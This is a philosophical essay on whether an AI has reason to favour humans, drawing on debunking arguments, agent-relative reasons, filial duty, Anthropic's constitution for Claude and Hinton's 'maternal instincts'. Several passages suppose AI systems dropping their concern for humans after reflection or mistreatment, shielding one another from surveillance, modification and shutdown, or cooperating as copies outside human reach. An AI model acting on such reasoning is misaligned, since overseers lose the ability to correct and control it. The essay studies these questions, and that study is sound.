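Some consequentialists have tried to keep partiality from lapsing by arguing that it is good in itself when each agent looks after its own. But an AI that believed this could often do better by helping a million other agents look after theirs. Peter Railton suggests that people should cultivate loving dispositions, because people who calculate all the time can't have close relationships. These dispositions will sometimes lead them to help a friend when they could do slightly more good for a stranger. On Railton's view such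 an act is wrong, though nobody should blame them for it. People can accept this because they can't switch their affections on and off. But an AI able to modify itself might regard its kindness to humans as a source of errors and remove it.

### Why evolution might discredit partiality

Someone who rejects these reductive accounts can reply that partiality needs no further justification, because it is simply obvious that we owe more to our own children. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have tried to undermine this confidence by explaining where it comes from. The argument first appeared in de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, and it goes roughly like this:

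1. Evolution would have made people inclined to favour themselves, their relatives and those who cooperate with them, whether or not they had any moral reason to do so.
2. This explains why it seems obviously right to favour one's own.
3. If a process that has nothing to do with moral truth explains why a belief seems obvious, its seeming obvious is little evidence that it is true.
4. Evolution doesn't explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally, since helping strangers at a cost to oneself usually makes one's genes less likely to spread. Our capacity to reason is a better explanation.
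5. So when the two beliefs conflict, we should trust the belief that everyone's good matters equally.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, quote the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who said he would not lay down his life for his brother but would for two brothers or eight cousins. Siblings share half their genes on average, and first cousins an eighth. Singer and de Lazari-Radek describe their own argument, which they aim mainly at egoism, as persuasive but not decisive.

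Roger Crisp, who has debated the argument with de Lazari-Radek and Singer for over a decade, questions how far the two beliefs differ. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (Crisp 2025), he replies that people can claim to find a duty to their children self-evident, just as utilitarians claim to find impartial benevolence self-evident. He suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject such extreme impartiality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also cite agreement among major traditions, including Confucianism, but Crisp thinks benevolence in those traditions is very far from the utilitarian kind, and Mengzi's dispute with the Mohists supports him. Crisp has nevertheless become more sympathetic to de Lazari-Radek and Singer's side. He would be less inclined to doubt the rationality of aliens who put no weight on whether a benefit went to themselves or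 to someone else than that of aliens who threw away something valuable for no reason.

Guy Kahane's reply is more damaging. In *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), he points out that the principle of equal weight is empty until we know what is good for individuals. Most people would start with the belief that pain is bad. But few beliefs, if any, have a better evolutionary explanation, since animals that enjoyed injury would have left few descendants. If evolutionary origins discredit partiality, they also discredit the belief that pain is bad.

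De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that careful reasoning confirms that pain is bad, even though evolution also made us believe it. Defenders of partiality can say the same about their own belief. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could instead argue that we may rely on our deepest convictions when we answer sceptics, but many people's deepest convictions include duties to their children. They could also give up the idea that moral truths exist independently of our attitudes. The origins of those attitudes would then no longer discredit them, but this would defend partiality too. Kahane concludes that the argument discredits either both beliefs or neither.

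He also considers what would be left after removing every belief that evolution could explain. Beliefs in the value of contemplating philosophical truths or of celibate communion with God might survive, since evolution is unlikely to have favoured them, but the belief that suffering matters would not. An AI that applied the argument thoroughly might therefore lose both its partiality to humans and its belief that pain is bad, and its impartiality would then be of little benefit to anyone.

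### When training, not evolution, instils the partiality

An AI's partiality to humans would come mostly from human writing and from what developers rewarded. De Lazari-Radek and Singer come close to this case in their reply to the philosopher Brad Hooker, who argued that evolution can't explain all of our ordinary moral beliefs about relatives. They say that people learn morality from their parents and elders, so it would not be surprising if that morality were skewed towards the elders' interests. An AI that learned its morality from humans could likewise suspect that a rule putting humans first was skewed towards human interests.

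The suspicion is stronger if the instilled belief would have been the same whatever the truth was. Being drilled in arithmetic doesn't give a child a reason to doubt her sums, because her teacher would have taught her different answers if those had been correct. Developers, however, would probably train an AI to protect humans whether or not humans deserved special protection, because they are human and want to survive. In Kahane's example, cult followers who discover that they admire their leader only because someone brainwashed them should conclude that they have no reason to think he is great.

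But training also weakens the contrast between partiality and impartiality in step 4 of the argument. Making sacrifices for strangers usually makes a person's genes less likely to spread, so it is surprising that people came to believe in doing it. An AI's belief that all minds matter equally would be unsurprising, because its training text includes Godwin and Singer, and developers may reward even-handed answers. An AI would therefore have much the same reason to distrust its impartiality as its partiality, and its belief that suffering is bad would be open to the same doubt.

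The AI might try to distinguish between these beliefs by asking how the people who wrote its training text came to hold them. If humans reached impartiality by reasoning and inherited partiality from their ancestors, an AI could treat the writing about impartiality as better evidence. This would repeat the original argument at second hand, so Kahane's reply would apply to it too. The argument would also do less to discredit a belief in putting humans before AI systems, because the partiality that natural selection explains is mostly toward relatives and allies, and our ancestors had no AI systems to compete with.

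Debunking arguments also concern whether a belief is justified. A mother who learns that evolution explains her love for her son might lose confidence that she *ought* to favour him, but she would still love him. An AI's care for humans could similarly survive the loss of any theory that supported it, if the AI had no strong wish to make its concern follow its theory. But someone without that wish would be less likely to extend her concern through reflection.

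### Agent-relative reasons

The most common reason to expect a reflective agent to abandon partiality is probably the idea that it is inconsistent. Whether it is inconsistent depends on the difference between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's version, a reason is agent-relative if its general form essentially refers to the person who has it. "She is *my* friend" is agent-relative, while "It would reduce suffering" is agent-neutral, since anyone who could reduce the suffering has that reason.

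In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter and Paul could each buy Mary a meal, and her enjoyment of it gives both of them a reason to do so. If Peter is also Mary's friend, he has a second, agent-relative reason that Paul lacks, even if Paul is richer and could buy her a better meal. Being nearby doesn't give anyone an agent-relative reason. A man on a river bank has a duty to help someone drowning in front of him, but anyone else standing there would have the same duty. So if humans are simply the beings an AI is best placed to help, it has no agent-relative reason to help them.

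A mother who favours her son can be consistent, as King Xuan could about his father, if she accepts that every other mother has the same kind of reason to favour her own child. She doesn't have to claim that her son matters more than other children, or that there is any magic in the pronoun "my", since the word works the same way for everyone who uses it.

An AI might widen its concern by reasoning that if human pain is bad, pig pain is bad too. It would then have an agent-neutral reason to relieve both. It could still have an agent-relative reason to put humans first, so consistency about pain doesn't settle whether it should. An AI would be in a weaker position if it put humans first because it thought they mattered more than any other beings. That is a claim about humans' own importance, so other minds would have as much reason to accept it as the AI did, and the AI would have to point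 to something about humans that justified it.

But the same wording also makes racial partiality consistent, since a racist can agree that people of every race should favour their own. Consistency therefore doesn't show that any particular kind of partiality is justified. To justify one, an agent needs an account of why the relationship matters, such as Scheffler's.

Keeping one's own partiality also differs from endorsing partiality as a rule for everyone. Singer endorses a rule that lets parents favour their children, although he thinks the justification for it is impartial. An AI could agree with him about parents and be impartial itself, since guilt and instinct would not be obstacles for it. But an AI that favoured its makers because they were its own would have to accept that other AI systems had similar reasons to favour their own. If those systems regarded one another as their own,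 humans could end up competing with them for help.

Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a rule of partiality can also work out badly for everyone who follows it. Suppose two sick children each face four days in hospital. Each parent has time either to shorten their own child's stay by one day or to shorten the other child's by three. If both parents help their own child, each child spends three days in hospital. If both help the other's child, each spends one. The parents can therefore do better for their own children by agreeing to help each other's. AI systems that each looked after a different group of people could face the same problem. This is a reason for them to cooperate, and Parfit thought it was also a reason to move ordinary morality closer to impartiality. But it doesn't show that a parent has no special reason to help her own child.

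### What an AI would need to have a reason to favour humans

If one of these accounts of partiality is true, whether it gives an AI a reason to put humans first depends on facts about the AI and its dealings with people.

| Source of the reason | What it requires of the AI | Whom it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | A lasting commitment to people that is central to its aims | Whoever the commitment covers, possibly all humans |
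| Relationships | A relationship that it has good reason to value | The people in that relationship |
| Individuals | A relationship that enables someone's value to give it special reasons | The people in that relationship |
| Promises and gratitude | Having made a promise or received a benefit | The people to whom it made the promise or who provided the benefit |
| Vulnerability | Power over those who depend on it | All dependent beings, human or not |
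| Division of labour | Being better placed to help humans than to help others | Humans, for as long as this is true |

A project could cover all humans, even those the AI had never dealt with, and it needn't end when the AI could do more good elsewhere. But on the usual reading, projects permit the AI to favour humans without requiring it to. An AI with a different project would be equally permitted to pursue that instead.

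Relationships could give an AI duties, but most people have had little to do with any particular AI system. *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love* excludes purely transactional contacts, such as paying a supermarket cashier, from the relationships that could create special duties. Many people's exchanges with a chatbot are also purely transactional. If the article's conditions for love between adults also applied to AI, the concern would have to be mutual, so people who wanted an AI to owe them something on this basis would need to care about its interests and respect its values, if it had any.

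Special duties could cover everyone only if an AI had a relationship with humanity as a whole. This isn't absurd, since some philosophers think people have special duties to their compatriots, most of whom they will never meet. Lange also includes members of one's own species among those to whom people might owe such duties. That would give humans a reason to favour one another, but it wouldn't give an AI a reason to favour humans. If AI systems counted as something like a species, it could give an AI a reason to favour other AI systems. A relationship between makers and what they made would suit humans better, although philosophers disagree about what children owe their parents.

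None of these accounts gives every possible AI a reason to put humans first. An AI that had no human origins, no project involving humans and no past dealings with them might still have strong reasons to help them, but these would be the same reasons it had to help any other beings like them. On most of these accounts, whether an AI has reason to put humans first depends at least as much on what humans and AI systems have done for one another as on how well the AI reasons.

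## What a created mind might owe its makers

Most grown children think they owe their parents something, but few can say exactly what or why. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation*, Brynn Welch describes another puzzle besides the one about unchosen ties. Parents have a duty to feed and shelter their children, and we don't normally owe people anything for doing their duty.

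The main accounts of filial duty base it on a debt, gratitude, something like friendship, the special goods that parents and children can give each other, or the fact that parents are the source of their child's existence. Like a child, an AI didn't choose its makers. But a company builds and trains an AI to be used, and few people would consider that a good reason to have a child.

### Is existing a benefit?

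A developer might say that its AI owes it everything, since the AI wouldn't exist without the developer. This assumes that existing is a benefit. A benefit usually leaves someone better off than she would otherwise have been. But if a woman's parents had never had her, she wouldn't have been worse off, because she wouldn't have existed.

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit granted that causing someone to exist can't be *better* for her than the alternative, but thought it could still be *good* for her if her life was worth living. If doctors benefit a newborn girl by saving her life, it would be odd to say that starting that life minutes earlier did nothing for her. Parfit thought people could reasonably hold this view, but he didn't think he had proved it.

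If he is right, an AI could benefit from being created only if its life could go well or badly for it. An AI without feelings could still care about people, but one without welfare would have nothing to be grateful for. So people can't say an AI should be grateful for its existence while denying that its life can go well. If its life can go well, its makers presumably have duties to it too.

### Debt

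On the debt theory, children must repay what their parents invested in them, including time, effort and money. A child owes this debt even if her parents don't need the repayment or aren't on speaking terms with her, unless they release her from it. For example, if billionaires pay $200,000 for their daughter's education, she owes them for it.

Hardly anyone defends the theory in this form. Confucius, Aristotle and Aquinas all called filial duty a debt, but Welch reads them as meaning gratitude and piety. The standard objection is that parents aren't lenders. A bank lends money because it expects repayment, and we would think badly of parents who raised a child on those terms.

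This objection is much weaker for an AI, because a company that trains one for the market is an investor and expects a return. But a debt would give humans little protection. Suppose a company spends $500 million on an AI that earns $600 million after running costs in its first year (invented numbers). The AI would repay its debt within the year. Until then it would owe only the company, which could cancel or sell the debt, and people who had never dealt with the company would have no claim.

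Jan Narveson argues instead that children should repay their parents because repayment makes raising children a rational investment and so encourages people to do it. Customers already give AI companies that incentive. An AI might also not want to encourage companies that it thought mistreated the minds they made.

### Gratitude for gifts that serve the giver

Welch applies to families an account of gratitude developed by Fred Berger and Claudia Card. On their account, gratitude is a response to someone's good will. A man should be grateful to a passer-by who risks her life to save him from drowning, though she has no right to demand his gratitude. He should also be grateful to someone who tried to help him and failed, but not to someone who helped him by accident. If parents fed and taught their daughter because they cared about her, she owes them gratitude even though she never asked for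 their help and they had a duty to give it. Berger thought that "a warm handshake at the legal age of independence" was not enough.

Critics doubt that filial duty is a kind of gratitude. Simon Keller points out that we owe more thanks to a friend who helps us move house despite hating the work than to one who enjoys it, but a child who was easy to raise doesn't owe her parents less. We can also usually settle a debt of gratitude with a card or flowers, whereas filial duties continue. Welch thinks these objections misread the gratitude theory, but she objects that it doesn't determine whether a daughter should send flowers or pay for her mother's nursing.

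The main difficulty with saying that an AI owes its makers gratitude is their motive. Berger mentions fictional parents who give a child every advantage to protect the family's social standing. The child may be glad of the advantages, but he doesn't owe his parents gratitude, because they weren't acting for his sake. A company that improves an AI so that customers will pay more for it is in much the same position.

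Some of the people who work on an AI may, alongside their other motives, want its life to go well. An engineer who persuaded her company to treat its AI better, for the AI's own sake, would have a claim on its gratitude, and so would someone who campaigned for its better treatment but had no part in making it. A colleague who only made the AI faster would have no such claim. Gratitude would therefore favour people who had tried to help AI systems rather than humans in general.

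Developers give AI systems desires as well as abilities, and might argue that a mind that enjoys its work has received a gift. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) considers AIs about as sophisticated as humans whose only desire is to serve people. They enjoy serving and could leave at any time, though they never want to. Bales argues that creating such AIs would impair their autonomy, their capacity to govern themselves. All their desires depend on someone else's; for example, they want to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room. The makers also chose these desires for their own benefit, and the desires run too deep for the AIs to get rid of them.

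Bales borrows a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele about two graduate students. Ann is industrious, while Beth is easy-going and thriving. The dean hypnotises Beth so that she becomes as industrious as Ann. Beth now presumably likes her work as much as Ann does, but it would be strange for her to thank the dean, who disapproved of her attitude and changed her without asking. Unlike Beth, an AI that has wanted to serve from the start had no earlier desires for its makers to replace. But they still gave it that desire for their own benefit, so they lacked the good will that would call for gratitude. If the AI felt grateful anyway, its makers might have installed that feeling too.

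The makers could reply that this AI wouldn't have existed without the desire to serve, because a system with different desires would have been a different system. Parfit discussed a similar defence of a 14-year-old girl who has a child and so gives the child a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so she hasn't made this one worse off. Most people still think she should have waited. Bales uses a harsher case from Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child to sell it into slavery. Bales and Kavka both judge this wrong, even if the child would rather live as a slave than never have lived.

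Bales's argument applies only to AIs that want nothing except to serve. Labradors enjoy retrieving partly because people bred them to, but they have many other desires. Bales accepts that developers could make an AI serve people to some extent without impairing its autonomy if it had a broader range of desires, many of which it could revise. He also suspects that a maker can choose a being's goals without wronging it if the maker aims at the being's flourishing and leaves it free to decide how to pursue that. An AI that put humans first among many concerns could meet these conditions, and might then have reason to be grateful to its makers.

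### Friendship and special goods

Jane English denied that children owe their parents a debt for raising them. A child who asks her parents to pay for her education has received a favour and should return it, but if they offer because they want the best for her, she owes them nothing for it. English thought children should do for their parents what they would do for friends, depending on what each side needs and can give. A billionaire couple's daughter should phone them on their birthdays but needn't pay for their care. English thought this duty ends when parents and child no longer love each other.

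Keller objects that basing filial duties on friendship makes them too easy to escape. People may let a friendship lapse because their lives have gone in different directions, but we wouldn't accept that excuse from a man who neglected his parents. Joseph Kupfer argues that parents and children can't really be friends, because they are never equals. The parent has shaped the child's habits and her idea of herself.

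Kupfer's objection is even stronger for an AI, since a company that can retrain a system can change whether it wants friends. If AI systems later became much more powerful than people, the inequality would be large in the other direction. Jeske (2016), in *Filial duties*, also thinks that our most important obligations to our parents come from intimacy, if we have it, though we may owe them gratitude as well. If the same is true of AI, its most important obligations would be to the few people it was close to.

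Keller's own theory is based on special goods, which a parent can get from almost no one but the child, or a child from almost no one but the parent. Parents, for example, can watch someone develop from birth and feel that something of themselves will continue after they die. A lift to the shops is a generic good, because anyone can provide it. According to Keller, a child should provide a special good if the parent needs it, the child can provide it, and the parent has provided special goods to the child. This explains why filial duties don't end after one good deed, and why children who were easy to raise don't owe less.

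Welch objects to Keller's requirement that the relationship be reciprocal, which Keller uses to explain why parents who unreasonably disown a son may lose some of their claim on him. If reciprocity means that both sides must still be giving, a mother with dementia has no claim on her daughter. If it means only that both have benefited at some time, the parents who disowned their son keep their claim. Humans could end up like the mother with dementia, needing an AI's help with nothing left to offer it, and they would keep their claim only on the second reading.

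What an AI would owe its makers also depends on which goods are special. Keller lists medical care as a generic good, but Welch points out that long-term care becomes special in a society where only families provide it. By the same reasoning, a cure that only one AI could find would be a special good, so a very capable AI could owe its makers far more than any daughter owes her parents. But it would owe them this only if they had given it special goods too, and it is unclear whether training a product for sale does that.

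An AI's makers need an honest account of its aims, which would help them correct their mistakes and might come only from the AI itself. Giving this account is perhaps the closest an AI could come to a child's keeping in touch with its parents.

On Welch's own theory, which combines special goods with gratitude, children have a reason to provide what their parents need, unless the parents raised them expecting repayment or came to treat them merely as means. On this theory, a company that trained an AI only for profit would have no claim on it.

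### Piety

Aquinas thought that piety responds to something greater than a benefit. He called parents a "principle of our being and government", the source of both our existence and our upbringing. *Person‑Creating and Filial Piety* (Hunt 2023) develops a modern, non-religious version of this view. Hunt treats being a parent as a single long action, the creation of a person, which starts with bringing the child into existence and continues through years of feeding, playing and teaching. In Hunt's view, children respond to it mainly by becoming good people, which completes what their parents began. Piety also includes looking after aged parents, even through tasks anyone could do, such as cleaning the house or helping with online groceries.

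Hunt thinks his account explains things that gratitude can't. Parents can demand obedience from a young child, but a benefactor can't demand thanks. Children whose parents paid for luxury holidays received larger benefits than other children, but owe their parents roughly the same. And a son who gave his parents millions of dollars but took no other interest in them would have misunderstood what they were to him.

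An obvious objection is that causing someone to exist doesn't seem enough to create a claim on her. Jeske finds it implausible that parenthood itself is a basic source of duties. Hunt avoids part of the difficulty because he thinks parents are defined by what they aim at rather than what they cause. Someone who buys rice may help a farmer afford children, but he isn't their parent. A salesman who feeds a baby to demonstrate his brand of formula isn't its parent either.

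Wanting to make money wouldn't disqualify a company as a parent on this account. Hunt distinguishes the goal of an action from the motive for doing it. A mechanic who works for money is still fixing the car, and people who have children for bad motives are bad parents but still parents. The company's goal is a greater problem. Hunt says parents should set out to make a being that will flourish, not a concert pianist or a helper for their old age. A company that sets out to make a helpful product is therefore more like the salesman.

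Even if a company did count as a parent, piety might not lead its AI to put humans first. If children honour their parents mainly by being good, an AI would honour its makers the same way, which leaves open whether a good AI would favour humans. The daughter of a doctor who spent his life working in refugee camps might honour him best by working in one, even though he would like her to live nearer home.

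### What makers owe, and what happens if they fail

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that creating a mind puts the maker under obligations. They consider possible AIs that reason much as people do and can feel joy and suffering. Suppose you build such a robot for $1,000 and pay $10 a month to maintain it. After two years, you decide to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, you call it an ingrate and say that you owe it nothing because it owes you its life.

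A rancher might similarly defend killing a steer for meat by saying that it had a good life and that he wouldn't have raised it otherwise. Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure this defense works for steers, but they reject it for the robot. They compare the robot's owner with Ana and Vijay, who have a son, raise him happily for eight years and then decide they would rather buy a boat than keep supporting him. The parents can't easily find anyone else to look after him, so they kill him painlessly. They say they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that even if the boy in some sense owes his parents his existence, that doesn't entitle them to kill him.

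They think we would owe such an AI more than we owe a human stranger, because we would be responsible for its existence and much of its character, perhaps including how happy it normally was. People who bought or adopted the AI would have similar duties. The nearest comparison is sometimes a parent and sometimes an employer. If the AI lived in a simulated world that its maker controlled, the maker would be more like a god, and would probably have a god's duty to prevent needless suffering.

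A created mind may still have duties to its makers. Parents owe a baby far more than it owes them, but that changes as the child grows up and the parents grow old. If both sides have duties, though, one side's failure might release the other. Schwitzgebel and Garza begin with a quotation from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in which the creature promises to be "mild and docile" if his maker does his part. The theories of filial duty differ on what a child owes a parent who has failed in their own duties.

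| Source of the duty | What the created mind owes a maker who has failed it |
|---|---|
| Debt | What the maker spent, perhaps less compensation for the failure |
| Gratitude | Thanks only for what the maker did for the mind's own sake |
| Friendship | Nothing, once the relationship has ended |
| Special goods | Less, if the maker unreasonably broke off the relationship |
| Piety | Less, since someone who neglects a parent's work is to that extent not a parent |

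If a maker mistreated the mind it created, only the duties that came from their relationship would lapse. When Frankenstein breaks his promise to make the creature a companion, the creature kills Frankenstein's best friend and bride. Even if he owed his maker less, he still had a duty not to kill them. An AI whose developers had treated it badly would likewise still have the duties that everyone has to everyone else. But if it put humanity first only because of what its developers had done for it, all of humanity would lose that priority because a few people had treated it badly.

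### What Anthropic says to Claude

At least one company has written to its own AI system about these duties. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses the document in training. Its authors include several Claude models. Fortune (2026) called Anthropic's public concern for Claude's possible wellbeing unusual for a technology company.

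Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's efforts to oversee, correct or shut it down during the current period of AI development. It gives the reason that humans can't yet verify whether an AI's values are good enough to trust, and doesn't present the request as repayment for having made Claude. Anthropic says it will in turn try to fulfil its own obligations to Claude, including explaining its reasoning, developing ways for Claude to disagree, giving appropriate weight to Claude's interests, asking for its views on major decisions that might affect it, and giving it more autonomy as trust grows. Anthropic has also committed to keeping the weights (the numbers produced by training) of the models it releases for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them.

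Anthropic compares itself to a parent, but says it has much more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and a commercial incentive too. It also compares Claude to an employee who believes in the company's mission, but notes that Claude's rights, compensation and consent differ from an employee's. It says a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure. Anthropic apologises if Claude matters in itself and the company is adding unnecessarily to Claude's burdens. It asks "What do Claude and Anthropic owe each other?" and says it can't yet answer definitively.

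Anthropic's commitments make the relationship a little more like an exchange of promises, which would explain duties more easily than birth does. But a promise binds only someone who was free not to make it, and Anthropic trains Claude on the document that asks for its cooperation. The company itself questions what sort of consent Claude can give. The exchange also involves only Claude and Anthropic. Most people have promised Claude nothing, yet Anthropic wants it to care about humanity as a whole.

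### Who the makers are

If an AI has filial duties, it owes them to whoever counts as its parent. Welch (2012), in *Why You Should Be Nice To Your Parents*, considers three definitions of a human parent: a person who biologically caused the child to exist, a person who raises it, or a person who has the duty to raise it. She thinks the last is the most promising, though it leaves hard cases.

The engineers who train an AI do much of the work of raising it. But they do it as employees, and may leave for another company before the AI is finished. Hunt says that a parent can't delegate parenting and that no one can be hired as a parent. A daycare worker can resign in a way that a mother can't. If the engineers counted as parents, the AI would have filial duties to perhaps a few hundred people.

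The company better fits Welch's third definition, since it decided to make the AI and would presumably be responsible for it. An AI with filial duties to a company might side with it against everyone else, which would be bad for most humans.

The remaining candidates are the people whose writing the developers used, and they have some claim. Anthropic describes Claude as having emerged mainly from "a vast wealth of human experience". Two companies that trained systems on the same human writing would probably get similar minds, whereas a company that trained a system only on weather records would get nothing like them. An AI's first ideas about kindness or loyalty would come from the people who wrote about them, who far outnumber the engineers.

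But most of the theories don't fit the writers well. The writers didn't mean to make an AI, so Hunt wouldn't count them as parents. He points out that a guest may teach a child a new word without becoming her parent. Someone who posted a soup recipe in 2009 wasn't acting out of good will towards a future AI, so the AI owes her no gratitude and isn't her friend either. She may have a claim to payment for the use of her work, but the company that used it seems to be the one that owes her. The special goods theory may fit best, because only human writers could have supplied that writing, though no single writer's contribution was irreplaceable.

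So filial duty extends to humanity as a whole only if the writers are the makers, the answer the theories support least. Even then, it needs another step to reach everyone, because many people, including every baby, have never published a word, and a large share of the writers are dead. One could argue that writers only recorded a language and a way of life that everyone around them had helped to make. Hunt describes patriotism as piety towards one's country as a kind of parent, and a country includes many citizens who have done nothing for the patriot personally. An AI might similarly regard humanity as the country that formed it. It might also care for future people because the writers would have wanted it to, as a grown daughter might look after her younger brothers for her mother's sake.

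If an AI learned mainly from the writing of earlier AI systems, those systems would be its makers in this sense, and humans would be more like its grandparents. A filial duty to the writers would then favour AI systems, at least in the first place.

### Having a duty and being moved by it

Someone can have a duty and ignore it. A man may know that he ought to visit his mother and not go, while his friend visits a mother who treated him badly and to whom he owes nothing. Humans would be safer with an AI like the friend than with one like the man, so proving that AI systems owed humans something wouldn't by itself protect anyone. Similarly, Anthropic explains its reasons for wanting Claude to accept oversight, but says that it doesn't want Claude's safety to depend on Claude agreeing with those reasons.

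Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would have the motive. In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, another online supplement to their book, they point out that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young care for their parents in only a few species. They think humans are an exception because human childhoods are long and people gain a great deal from living in groups. Grown children can help raise their siblings, and old people can pass on knowledge and look after grandchildren. People who cared for their parents therefore tended to have more surviving relatives, and cultures that encouraged such care had an advantage. None of this is likely to be true of an AI.

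They also consider whether an AI might pick up human attitudes from its training data. They expect its preferences to be related to human ones only in a strange and complicated way, and they think that if it did develop something like filial feeling, that would probably be bad. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, yet people mostly care about things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sex and good food, and hardly at all about how many descendants they have. Training an AI to love its parents could likewise leave it caring about something that only went along with filial care in training, even if it understood exactly what humans mean by filial duty. It might preserve people like insects in amber, keep them alive against their will, or stop them having children and give the last generation a modestly comfortable life while it took the rest of the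 universe.

The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that evolution explains how humans came to have filial feelings, but a system trained on human writing would not need the same history to acquire them. Language models write fluently though they had no ancestors who gained from speech, and some have chosen to save one human over many animals though they are not human. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that culture helped to spread filial responsibility, and an AI can learn at least the written part of a culture. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI is as unlikely as a lizard to learn filial attitudes.

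It does less to answer the worry about distortion. A model's choices in test dilemmas show that human attitudes can affect its behaviour, but not that it would act well towards people in situations unlike any in its training. Human filial care can go wrong too, as when a son who can't bear the thought of his mother falling moves her into a nursing home she hates. She can argue with him, and his sister may take her side, but people who depended on a much more powerful AI might have no one to appeal to. Each of the outcomes Yudkowsky and Soares describe overrides what people want for themselves, so an AI that thought it owed its makers a say in their own lives, as well as care, would be much less dangerous. But developers would have to get the AI to care about giving people that say, and this concern could be distorted in the same way.

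## Whom AI systems favour, and what ties they have to humans and to each other

An AI could be very partial without favouring humans. A mother's love for her son protects him, but when food is short it can make things worse for the boy next door. If having made an AI gives humans no claim on it, or gives a claim only to one company, people would have to rely on some other tie to it. AI systems may also have ties to one another, which could lead them to favour each other at humans' expense.

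### Mothers and babies

Hinton's proposal to give AI "maternal instincts" would have it care for humans because of what they need, whatever they have done for it. He thinks AI is least likely to threaten humanity if it acts like a mother (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He expects a superintelligent AI to want to survive and gain more control, so he doubts that people could keep it in check. The only case he could cite of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother and her baby. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said, according to Fortune (2025).

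This tie has advantages for humans. A baby has done nothing to earn its mother's care, and it can't lose its claim to that care by treating her badly, whereas makers who mistreated an AI might lose theirs. If an AI regarded every person as its child, the tie would cover people who had never used the AI and people not yet born.

But mothers' instincts attach to particular babies. In a burning maternity ward, a mother runs to her own child, though the others are just as helpless. Pregnancy, birth and contact help a mother attach to the right infant, and developers would need something in training that made an AI attach to humans. If the AI attached to anything helpless, its attachment would extend to animals and small AI systems too. If it trained its own successor, that successor would be more like its baby than humanity is.

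Mothers also make most of the decisions. A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, but it can't choose where the family lives. Children grow out of this position, but people would stay in it for as long as AI was far ahead of them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem the wrong way, and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, preferred to aim for collaborative relationships between people and AI systems. Hinton could reply that collaboration requires both sides to be able to refuse, which babies can't do. But he admits that he doesn't know how anyone would build a maternal instinct into AI.

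### Users, promises and a shared past

A nurse owes her patients care that she doesn't owe other sick people, because of her job. An AI assistant has a similar role towards its users, and perhaps towards the business that deploys it. Such duties are fairly clear and don't depend on affection, but they cover only the people the AI serves, and they can oblige it to act against others. An AI that negotiates rents for a landlord, for example, is supposed to get tenants to pay more. Some public roles cover more people, such as that of a firefighter, who has to rescue whoever is in the building. A developer could give an AI a role like that towards all of humanity. But whoever assigned the role could also change it, and the special duty would end with the role, as a firefighter's does when she resigns.

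An AI that makes a promise owes a duty only to the people who received it, though others can benefit. Someone who promises a dying friend to look after her children has a duty that helps the children, even if they never hear of it. So an AI could promise a few people to protect everyone. But whoever receives a promise can usually release the one who made it. If the AI had promised only its developer, the developer could release it from protecting everyone else, whereas a promise to many governments would be harder to cancel. The doubt about whether Claude can freely promise Anthropic anything would apply to these promises too.

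Old friends are tied by a shared history that new acquaintances lack, however charming they are. A woman who had consulted the same AI every day for ten years might likewise have some claim on it. Her neighbour who had never used it would have no such claim, unless an AI can have a history with humanity as a whole. But developers often replace their models, and a model may remember little from one conversation to the next, so the history might exist only on the woman's side.

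Shared history also gives an AI reason to favour those it interacts with most. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, think that most of models' interactions may come to be with other AI systems. Some AI agents already direct others, review their work and run experiments on them. AI systems have so far shared more history with humans than with each other, but this could change.

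Of these ties, only dependence covers all humans without anyone having to arrange it, and it covers many other beings as well.

### What AI systems have in common

Two copies of the same model have identical weights, which makes them more alike than identical twins. Likeness alone is a poor basis for special duties, as the example of race shows, but people have often favoured those who resemble them. It is unclear which likeness would matter to an AI. A language model shares its hardware and way of working with other AI systems, but its vocabulary, jokes and most of its ideas about right and wrong with the people whose writing it learned from.

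AI systems might also take one another's side because they want the same things. Cassel and colleagues note that earlier work on AI welfare lists confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as apparent harms to an AI. These are also standard ways to oversee AI systems, so an AI that sympathised with another might try to shield it from them. But AI systems can also be rivals. If two compete for computer chips, for example, each may get more from a human supplier than from the other.

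Copies of an AI have a reason to cooperate that doesn't require sympathy. Suppose two copies that can't communicate must each choose whether to share a resource or keep it. If both share, each gets 3. If both keep, each gets 1. If only one shares, the keeper gets 4 and the sharer gets nothing. Two strangers may both keep, because keeping gives each of them more whatever the other does. But a copy can reason that the other, having the same mind and facing the same choice, will almost certainly make the same decision. It should then share, because the realistic outcomes are 3 each or 1 each.

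Philosophers dispute this reasoning because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. But copies that accepted it could rely on one another without contracts or police. An AI probably couldn't reason this way about humans, who don't think enough like it, so people who dealt with a large group of copies would be outside the arrangement. Copies with different aims, such as one working for a buyer and another for the seller, would also find it harder to reason this way.

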